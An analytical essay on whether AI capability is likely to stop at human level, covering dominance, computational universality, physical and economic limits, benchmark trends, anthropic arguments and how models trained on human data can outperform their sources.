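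Suppose an accountant's mind ran twice as fast and she had a flawless notebook that let her store anything and find any entry at once. Her new mind would dominate her old one, meaning it would do at least as well at every task and better at some. She could still do everything she could do before, since she could pause or ignore the notebook. She would also get six hours of thought in a three-hour exam, and she could multiply two ten-digit numbers without losing track of a digit. The extra speed wouldn't help while she waited for bread to rise, but it wouldn't hurt either.

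The accountant must be able to turn off her extra speed. Otherwise an hour's wait would feel like two, and boredom might make her a worse nightwatchman. If she can turn it off, Kelly's trade-offs don't rule out the example. They apply to a designer with a fixed budget, who must give up one thing to get another, but the accountant has received more of two useful things without giving anything up.

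Chalmers would not call someone more intelligent just because she thinks faster, since he doesn't count speed. He might call an accountant more intelligent if she lacked some of the harmful mutations that Grace describes. If those mutations bring no benefits, she would reason at least as well without them about everything and better about some things.

The improved accountant dominates only her former self, and the world chess champion would probably still beat her at chess. If the champion were sped up instead, he would be above the human range at timed chess. A mind that dominated every person would have to match the best person alive at every task, which is far more demanding than surpassing everyone at one.

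Dominance also fails if everything counts as a task. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, there is a first situation in which they make different choices. Some environment leads to that situation, then gives full reward forever to any agent that chooses as the first one does and nothing to any other. The first agent does better there, so the second can't dominate it. The accountant would have the same problem in a contest that secretly gave the prize for a wrong product, because her old self might drop a digit and win.

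So anyone who relies on dominance has to say which tasks count. Most people would include proving theorems, diagnosing patients and winning at chess, but not winning secret prizes for bad arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that such a list reflects human interests. But a list assumes much less than a scale, because it doesn't require weighting the tasks, and the tasks on it are the ones people have in mind when they ask whether AI will stop at human level.

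### Whether only speed and memory could differ

The physicist David Deutsch thinks human beings can understand anything that can be understood. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can provide them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He thinks there is nothing else we could lack, because brains, like computers, are universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that any other machine can.

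The claim about machines has good support. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues from physics that no machine, however intelligent, will compute anything that can't be computed by a Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer. At most, a better machine could do a computation with fewer resources, as quantum computers would when factoring large numbers.

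How long a task takes matters a great deal to anyone with a limited lifespan. A proof might have ten billion steps, each easy enough for a schoolchild to check. A person who checked one step a second for 16 hours a day would need about 476 years to finish. A machine that checked a million steps a second would finish in under three hours.

Deutsch could say that the person should let the computer check the proof. The person would then know that the theorem is true, but not why. Six people could divide the steps and spend 80 years each, but none of them would have followed the whole proof. A shorter proof may exist, but there is no general guarantee of one. If we could always calculate a maximum length for a theorem's shortest proof, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Church and Turing showed that no computer can do this in general.

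Yampolskiy proposes much the same test in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). He suggests looking for tasks that a fast computer could learn in seconds but a person couldn't finish learning in 120 years, a very optimistic lifespan. Such tasks would be impossible for humans in practice. If Deutsch is right that minds can differ only in speed and memory, then the claim about better reasoning in the first strand of the possible-minds argument fails. The second strand is unaffected, because a mind with much more speed and memory than ours could still dominate us.

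It is also doubtful that people are universal in the sense required. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so a limit on memory also limits which theories a person can entertain. Another adds that people couldn't check whether some idea was beyond them, because they would have to think of it first. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch about differences between people. In an American literacy survey, 21 to 24 per cent of adults were at the lowest level, unable to do things like total a bank deposit slip. Someone who insists that these adults could, in principle, have created the theory of quantum computing has to accept that universality is compatible with huge differences in what minds actually achieve. Universality would then be no reason to expect a small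 difference between people and machines.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the no-free-lunch theorem

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck" because we don't have the memory to search through many lines of play. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

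Yampolskiy quotes a better, earlier example from LeCun. Each optic nerve carries about a million fibres from the eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one of an infant's optic nerves and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well through that eye, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

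The no-free-lunch theorem underlies this part of the dispute. It states that any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, someone who sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to guess the third will be right for four of the eight possible sequences, whatever rule they use. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the rule "switch" is right for the other four. "Always say 0" is right for 000, 010, 100 and 110.

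The theorem is compatible with a mind that is generally better than ours, though people sometimes take it to rule one out. It applies equally to a person and a coin, so if it ruled out such a mind, it would also rule out a person being generally better than a coin. The theorem's average treats every problem as equally likely, which is nothing like the world we live in, as the AI researcher François Chollet points out in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. If real sequences tend to continue as they began, "repeat" beats "switch". Yampolskiy's own reply, that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, is less successful, because a procedure for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm and the theorem covers it too.

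Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of thing it learns from. But he claimed that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He granted that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, may not play strictly optimally, but he found it more impressive that people invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

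Both men could be right about the scrambled nerve. Fibres from neighbouring parts of the eye tend to fire together, so a computer could probably work out the original arrangement by comparing every pair. A person with a pencil could in principle do the same, but there are about 500 billion pairs, and comparing one a second without sleep would take nearly 16,000 years.

LeCun and Hassabis hardly disagree about whether a mind could perform better than humans do, which is the question that matters for premise 2. LeCun calls humans specialised because he thinks better performance is possible, and Hassabis doesn't claim that people are optimal. LeCun doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence, but that is an objection to premise 3.

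### When an AI counts as having reached human level

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a February 2026 Comment in *Nature* that current large language models have general intelligence. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that by general intelligence they mean breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, since no individual person has to meet those standards.

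Chen and his colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The second level includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels.

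Philosophers responded quickly, many of them under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent, so behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent. Legg and Hutter had considered this objection in 2007 and replied that they didn't care how an agent succeeds. They are right for the purposes of the possible-minds argument, which concerns what a system can do, so a look-up table that outperformed every scientist would count as above human level.

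Daniel Story's objection is more relevant here, because it concerns how the Comment defines general intelligence: the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The Comment dismisses criticism based on tasks that need a body as anthropocentric bias, though its own definition is anthropocentric. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticizes the Comment for shifting from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", and concludes that the question itself is the bigger problem.

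The phrase "reaches human level" is ambiguous because an AI's abilities are uneven. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands, which flooded first. Theorem proving and chess were in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination were on the peaks. Computers reach human level in each ability at a different time, so there is no single moment when they reach it overall.

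The conclusion of the possible-minds argument is nearly true by definition if "reaches human level" means reaching it at the last and hardest task. By the time an AI could match an ordinary person at the task the AI does worst, it would dominate that person, meaning it would be at least as good at every task and far better at many. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Susan Schneider's remark that today's chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" to match a normal human exactly.

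The more informative reading is that, for any given task, an AI that enters the human range is unlikely to stay within it. This version could be false, since AI might pass the best humans at programming but remain for decades at the level of an average manager at running a team. It also needs more evidence, because passing human level at one task may be little evidence about the next.

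## Whether any limit lies close to human level

AI progress will presumably end somewhere, because every machine has limits. But human level would be a natural stopping point only if one of those limits took effect within the human range. Possible limits come from biology, physics, the rising cost of research, and an argument about what kind of mind we should expect to have.

### Constraints on the brain

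Carlsmith lists the constraints on the human brain and the ways a machine could avoid them.

| Constraint | The brain | A machine |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | About 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), all inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Energy | About 20 watts | Can draw megawatts |
| Speed of signals between parts | At most some hundreds of metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second, using light |
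| Memory | Has to fit in the same skull | Owners can add more |
| Reliability | Tires within hours and degrades over decades | Doesn't tire, and technicians can replace worn parts |
| Input and output | Senses and muscles | Can also copy files directly |
| Upkeep | Carries its own blueprints and repair mechanisms | Factories and technicians can do this from outside |

A machine has its own version of most of these constraints, but they take effect much further out.

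Some of the brain's constraints make others worse. A larger brain needs longer wiring, so its parts take longer to exchange signals. At 100 metres per second, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that long could send a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain does, if we ignore switching delays.

The birth canal, MIRI's example of a bottleneck, is a limit that takes effect near human ability, but a data centre has no equivalent.

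Escaping a constraint doesn't guarantee a benefit. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours and has more neurons, but elephants can't do science, because a brain's organisation matters as well as its size. The table therefore removes several reasons to expect AI to stop at human level, but it doesn't show that a bigger machine will think better.

### First past the post, or close to the best

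MIRI describes humans as a young species and says that evolution has "only begun to explore" the possible designs for generally intelligent minds. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. A lineage whose intelligence rises slowly will start a civilisation soon after it becomes intelligent enough to do so. Culture then changes much faster than genes. Farming began only about 500 generations ago, so evolution has had little time to improve the brain since then.

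The reply is that natural selection had already been improving the brain for hundreds of millions of years. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so our ancestors would have needed a lot more food to support a wasteful design. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, which suggests that brains had stopped growing long before farming, perhaps because the benefits of a larger one no longer justified the extra energy.

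A rough calculation also suggests that the brain is efficient. If a synapse has to be about as precise as an 8-bit multiplication, then in a noisy physical system each signal takes about 100,000 charge carriers at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1.6 × 10^−15 joules. If the brain's synapses handle a total of 10^14 to 10^15 signals a second, they need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Moving the signals along the wiring takes about as much again. On these assumptions, the brain uses only about 5 to 50 times the minimum energy needed for its work. Nobody knows how precise synapses need to be, so the true figure could be well outside this range.

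Both sides could be right. Humans could be close to the best possible mind made of living cells and running on 20 watts, and still be barely intelligent enough to start a civilisation. Even if the first claim is true, it only limits intelligence per watt, and a machine can use more watts.

### Why 20 watts is no ceiling

One of our ancestors with a brain that used 40 watts instead of 20 would have had to find about 400 extra kilocalories of food a day, even during a famine. A company whose AI uses more power only has to pay a larger electricity bill.

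At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 20-watt brain for an hour would cost a fifth of a cent. A machine a thousand times less efficient would draw 20 kilowatts and cost $2 an hour, which is less than almost any professional earns. A machine a million times less efficient would cost $2,000 an hour. That would be too expensive for bookkeeping, but a drug company might pay it for a mind better than its best chemist.

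A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million human brains. The poor energy efficiency of today's computers makes machine thinking more expensive than it could be, but it doesn't limit how good that thinking can be.

### Limits from physics

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

minimum heat = k × T × ln 2

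Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs roughly 2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second on about 1,000 watts, so each operation takes about 5 × 10^−13 joules. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, which is a guess at the number of logical steps involved, Landauer's minimum is 2.9 × 10^−18 joules, and the chip uses about 170,000 times that. The minimum applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased very little could in principle use even less energy.

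In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could run. Under quantum mechanics, the maximum number of steps a system can take per second is proportional to its energy. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would convert its entire mass into energy for computing and take about 5 × 10^50 steps a second, some 10^32 times as many as the B200 on the same guess. Its contents would be as hot as a thermonuclear explosion, so nobody will build one. The laptop is useful only as an upper bound, and that bound is far too high to fall at human level.

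Engineers will run into other obstacles much sooner. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Packing more of them into the same area also risks overheating the circuit, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Thorstad concludes that obstacles like these will eventually slow progress along any route to better AI.

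This seems right, but the obstacles depend on how small transistors can be made and how much chip factories cost, and neither is related to how well a person thinks. When transistors stop shrinking, developers can still buy more chips or write better software. The task may also set a limit, for example when a game has a best possible move, but that limit differs from task to task.

### When each improvement costs more than the last

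Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that an intelligence explosion will make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks research usually slows down as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch.

Thorstad gives several examples. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

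Thorstad doesn't think using AIs as researchers would solve the problem. AIs might cope better than people with the growing mass of existing knowledge, but the easy discoveries would still run out, because their supply doesn't depend on who is looking for them.

Thorstad has two further reasons to expect slow growth. The first is that bottlenecks limit overall improvement. If nine-tenths of a program's work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the program would run only ten times faster. The second is that enormous increases in computing power have led to much smaller increases in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs,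 in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

These are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, though they don't rule one out, since some models that predict explosive growth already assume, as Thorstad notes, that research becomes less productive. They are much weaker reasons to expect AI to stop at human level. In Thorstad's own example of chess and Go, linear gains were enough to take machines past the best human players. In another of his examples, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because the industry spent more.

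Even with a fixed budget, rising costs don't have to stop progress. Suppose the first improvement to an AI system costs $100 million, each later one costs 20 per cent more than the one before, and a developer spends $1 billion a year.

| Years of spending | Improvements completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 29 |

Progress becomes very slow, but the improvements never stop. If the tenth brought the system to human level, the eleventh would arrive about seven months later.

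Thorstad more or less grants this. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he says that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He objects to the claim that many orders of magnitude of improvement would follow. The possible-minds argument starts from an AI that has already reached human level, so it requires only a small advance beyond that.

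Progress could still stop if the gains shrank fast enough to add up to a fixed total, as in Chalmers's series that never exceeds 21 per cent, or if the next improvement cost more than anyone would pay. Either could happen at human level only by coincidence, unless something about that level makes the gains shrink or buyers lose interest.

The best candidate for a limit near human level is economic. Much of the demand for AI is for work that people already do, and a firm whose software keeps its accounts as well as a good accountant may see no reason to pay for better software. AI could well stay near human level in bookkeeping, then. But in drug discovery, software security or trading, being slightly better than the best rival is worth a great deal, and the rival will often be another company's AI. If developers did lose interest in going further, premise 4 would fail because they had chosen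 to stop, so human level still wouldn't be a natural stopping point.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

If costs were already bringing progress to an end, we might expect to see it in measurements of AI systems. One of the broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that the best score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The best non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year.

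| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored about 167, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored thirteen months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gave about 165 for that week. AIgazine reports that another Epoch analysis dates the change of pace to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

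Small differences on the index mean little, since Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and includes the scores of several rivals. The rise since 2024 is far too large for this uncertainty to explain, so progress on these benchmarks has not levelled off.

The index is harder to relate to human level. According to an online summary entitled *Epoch AI*, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that doing well on a hard benchmark counts for more. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. No score represents an average person or the best person alive, so we can't tell from the index when AI entered the human range or whether it has left it.

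The scores also depend on which benchmarks go into an index. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index, mostly with internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored about the same on that index as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On a later version of the index, Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

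Later models have added to these doubts. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he judged that it was intelligent but had taken "steps back on many forms of usefulness". Benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained problems with checkable answers, and a model can improve at these while becoming worse to work with.

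A straight line on the index is also compatible with rising costs. The index leaves out what each point cost, and developers have spent far more on recent models than on early ones. This could be the pattern Thorstad found in chess and Go, where exponential growth in inputs produced steady growth in results. If so, progress will slow when spending can no longer grow so quickly. Nothing in the index suggests this will happen inside the human range, but the index doesn't rule it out.

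### Whether we should expect to be typical minds

Pereira (2017) argues in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that our having human minds is itself evidence that superintelligent minds will not be common. Pereira does not name any obstacle to superintelligence.

The argument builds on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you had been randomly selected from all the observers in some relevant group. Suppose that 95 per cent of people have one variant of a gene and 5 per cent have another. If you don't know which one you have, you should be 95 per cent confident that you have the common one. Conversely, if you know which variant you have but not which is common, you should expect yours to be the common one.

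Animals are an immediate difficulty because, if many of them are conscious, humans are a tiny minority of conscious beings and a random observer would probably not be human. Pereira responds by weighting each mind by how much conscious experience it has, so that a human counts for much more than a mouse. Similarly, a random point on the Earth's surface is probably in water, although there are more countries than oceans.

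Suppose people build an AI as far above us as we are above mice. If it is conscious, it will presumably have far more experience than a human. Others like it will probably follow, and before long they will have nearly all the experience there ever is. We would then be extremely unusual in having human minds. Pereira reasons that we should expect to be fairly typical, so such AIs probably never come to have most of the experience, which makes it less likely that people will build even one.

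To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose you begin 50 per cent confident that people will build these AIs. If they do, and the AIs are conscious, human-like minds will have 0.1 per cent of all experience. If they don't, human-like minds will have 50 per cent. You are 500 times as likely to find that you are human if people don't build the AIs, so your confidence that they will should fall to about 0.2 per cent.

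This depends heavily on the AIs being conscious. If they aren't, they have no share of all experience, so finding that you are human is no evidence about whether they will exist. If you think they are as likely to be conscious as not, your confidence that they will exist should fall only from 50 to about 33 per cent. Most of that remaining confidence is in superintelligent AIs that aren't conscious, which would be just as far above human level as conscious ones.

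Pereira considers this objection in the form of John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written instructions for answering questions in it, and argued that a digital computer likewise manipulates symbols without understanding them. Pereira replies that individual neurons don't understand anything either, and yet brains are conscious. A machine built more like a brain might be conscious even if Searle is right about digital computers. These are reasonable replies to the claim that no machine could be conscious, but Pereira's conclusion depends on the much stronger claim that superintelligent machines would be conscious.

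The sampling assumption is also open to dispute. It sounds odd to say that you could have been someone else, but Pereira offers a good defence from the philosopher John Leslie. Suppose three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because if everyone bets that way, five thousand people win and three lose. But in this example you already know that the five thousand will exist, whereas with AI the question is whether the later minds will exist.

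Some philosophers also assume that your own existence is evidence for possibilities that contain more observers, which is called the self-indication assumption. If we apply it to amounts of experience, as Pereira does with the sampling assumption, it cancels the effect. In the example with made-up numbers, the future with conscious AIs contains 500 times as much experience, so the self-indication assumption makes that future 500 times as likely to begin with, and your confidence goes back to 50 per cent.

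Even someone who accepts Pereira's reasoning doesn't have to expect AI to stop at human level. Pereira's claim is about the universe as a whole, and allows that a few civilisations might achieve superintelligence. It is also about minds that dwarf ours, so an AI only somewhat better than the best humans would count much less against it. Pereira adds that the argument makes human-level AI less likely too, and compares this with learning that a road is less than 100 miles long. That makes the road less likely to reach mile 10, but gives us no particular reason to think it ends there.

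## Whether training methods that reach human level can go past it

Even if nothing in biology or physics limits minds to human ability, AI could stop at that level because of how people build it. A method might be able to produce a system as capable as its makers but not a more capable one. Premise 3 is that this won't happen, and Chalmers gives the most careful argument for it.

### Extendible methods

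Chalmers starts from the fact that any new computing product is soon obsolete because somebody makes a better one. He expects the same of human-level AI and argues for this from three premises.

1. If people produce human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. If they do it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield an AI above human level.

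The second and third premises are true by the definition of an extendible method, so only the first needs defending.

Some methods that can reach human level cannot go past it. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not make the children geniuses. Brain emulation, which simulates a brain on a computer neuron by neuron, also has a limit. Making a crude emulation more accurate might help it think better, but once it behaves exactly like the original brain, further accuracy adds nothing.

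Chalmers thinks three other methods are probably extendible. If programmers wrote a human-level AI by hand, they could improve it as they have improved almost every other program. If it came from machine learning, they could improve the learning algorithm or let the AI learn for longer. The same goes for artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the best survive.

The first human-level AI doesn't have to come from one of these three. If it were a brain emulation, its owners could run it on faster hardware, alter it, and study it in ways that aren't possible with a living brain. Chalmers expects this work would soon lead to an extendible method.

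To go past human level, a method has to be extendible at that level, and improvement below it doesn't guarantee this. Emulation would improve up to human ability and then stop. The improvement also has to be in ability, since a new pocket calculator can be cheaper and lighter than the old one without getting more sums right. So we need to look at the methods developers actually use.

### Google DeepMind's assumption

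In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable human at a given task. Their safety plan therefore can't rely on human overseers alone, so it uses AI systems to help with oversight. They also assume that developers will keep using the current approach, which they define broadly as learning and search, improved by more computing power, more data and better algorithms. They cite an estimate that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's will be technically feasible by 2030.

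They support the "no human ceiling" assumption with three claims. The first is that machines have already clearly beaten people at several tasks. IBM's Watson beat two of the strongest players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape better than any scientist.

The second claim is that AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks. In 2020, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do arithmetic at a basic level. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 outscored people with PhDs on graduate-level science questions and ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that general systems were then still well below human experts on many tasks.

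The third claim is that there is no principled argument for expecting progress to stop at the level of the best humans. Their main evidence, which they call "somewhat anecdotal", is that they have looked for such an argument and not found one. They add that many superhuman systems work very differently from people, so human limits need not apply to them. They also note that capability has so far risen with computing power.

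The people searching know the field well, so their failed search is some evidence. But they don't describe the arguments they considered and rejected, so a reader can't judge how thorough the search was.

The first two claims also support each other less than they seem to. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured, and the best Go programs learned from winning and losing. General systems such as GPT-3 learned from things people had written, so the success of AlphaFold and the Go programs doesn't show that general systems can pass human level too. This matters more for premise 3 than for a safety plan, which only requires taking the possibility seriously.

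### The objection from human data

A language model is first trained to predict human text, and it scores better the more closely its predictions match what people wrote. A perfect score would make it a perfect mimic, which would also make the mistakes people make. On this view, training on human text is like brain emulation, because improving it only produces a more faithful copy of people.

This objection deserves more attention than the limits from physics and cost, because a dependence on human data would explain why progress stopped at human level in particular. The other limits could fall there only by coincidence.

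In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of it for a model trained on examples from several experts, each equally likely to have supplied any given example. If the model learns their combined behaviour exactly and answers in the same proportions as they do, it will score the average of their scores. At least one expert must be as good as the average, so the model can't beat them all.

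The proof depends on the model answering in the same proportions as the experts, and developers don't have to let it.

### How a mimic can beat the people it copies

Suppose a chess position has five legal moves. Each expert plays the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the other four 10 per cent. A model trained on their games learns these percentages. If it chooses moves in the same proportions, it will also be right 60 per cent of the time, but if it always plays the most common move, it will be right every time.

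Developers control this with a setting called temperature. They usually raise each probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Temperature | Best move | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.08% |

A low temperature works like a majority vote among the experts. It can even improve on a single expert who usually finds the right move but makes random slips.

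However, the experts' errors have to be scattered. Suppose that one position in four contains a trap. The experts find the best move 70 per cent of the time in ordinary positions but only 30 per cent of the time in traps, where those who miss it all make the same tempting mistake. They are still right 60 per cent of the time overall. The model that plays the experts' most common move is now right in every ordinary position but wrong in every trap, for a score of 75 per cent. If every position were a trap, the model would never be right, and any of the experts would do better.

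### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games from Lichess, a website with about a billion games from the first ten months of 2023. They trained three small models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The researchers did not give the models the rules of chess or any representation of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

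At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above that of any player whose games they had learned from. They lost this advantage at higher temperatures.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly but lose games through occasional blunders, because different players blunder in different ways.

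The third model didn't rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes more random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to measure, the stronger players' moves did vary less. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a small model that never sees the board might get stuck at about 1500 whatever games it learns from.

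A rating of 1500 is far below a master's, so the experiment shows a machine outperforming the players it learned from while staying well within the human range. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

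They first repeated the denoising result. Each of 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, but the model gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time. If 20 experts name the right country and the other 80 split among dozens of wrong ones, the right country is still the most common answer.

The second way is skill selection, in which the model learns each subject from the people who know it. This works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 20 per cent of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. On an equal mix of the two, each is right 55 per cent of the time. The model's score depends on who wrote the text it learned from on each subject, even if it only gives answers in the same proportions as they do.

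| Who wrote the text on each subject | How often the model is right |
|---|---|
| 90% by the specialist in it | 83% |
| Half by each person | 55% |
| 90% by the person who knows less | 27% |

In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts, the model still came close to a perfect score, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own subjects.

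The third way, skill generalisation, is to answer questions that none of the experts could. One expert might know which town a composer was born in, and another which province that town is in, while neither knows which province the composer comes from. The model learned almost all the single facts but struggled to combine them, answering 34 per cent of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37 per cent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, here the town, it got more than 60 per cent right.

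The model in that test was far smaller than today's leading ones, though earlier research and the team's first trials suggested that a larger model would not do much better without writing down the steps. Abreu and colleagues also point out that their scheme leaves out skill discovery. In all three cases, somebody already knew the answer or its parts.

Even so, skill selection could make a model more capable overall than any individual person. A model that only matched the best specialist in each field would still be at least as good as any given person in every field and better in some, because nobody is the best at everything.

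### Cunningham's model of imitation

The economist Cunningham had already described these three mechanisms under other names, along with two more, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). In his model, the answer to every question is a sum of hidden numbers, some with a minus sign. People see some of the answers and write them down, and a computer learns from what they wrote.

Suppose the hidden numbers are 10, 3 and 2, and Ann and Bob see only totals and the signs used to get them. Ann learns that adding all three numbers gives 15, and that subtracting the second instead of adding it gives 9. The totals differ by 6, which is twice the second number, so she can work out that the second number is 3. Bob also learns the total of 15, and that subtracting the third number instead of adding it gives 11, so he can work out that the third number is 2. Neither can work out the first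 number minus the other two, because Ann knows only the sum of the first and third numbers, and Bob knows only the sum of the first and second. A computer given both their notes can subtract 3 and 2 from 15 to get the first number, 10, and then subtract them again to get the answer, 5.

Anyone who read both sets of notes could do the same. The computer's advantage is that it has read far more than any person could.

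The model also includes cases where imitation doesn't help. If one person writes down everything they have observed, and the computer reasons as they do, it will give the same answers they would. If they write down only part of it, the computer will do worse than they do. It will also do worse than specialists in their own fields if people write a lot about things they don't understand. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories as a likely example.

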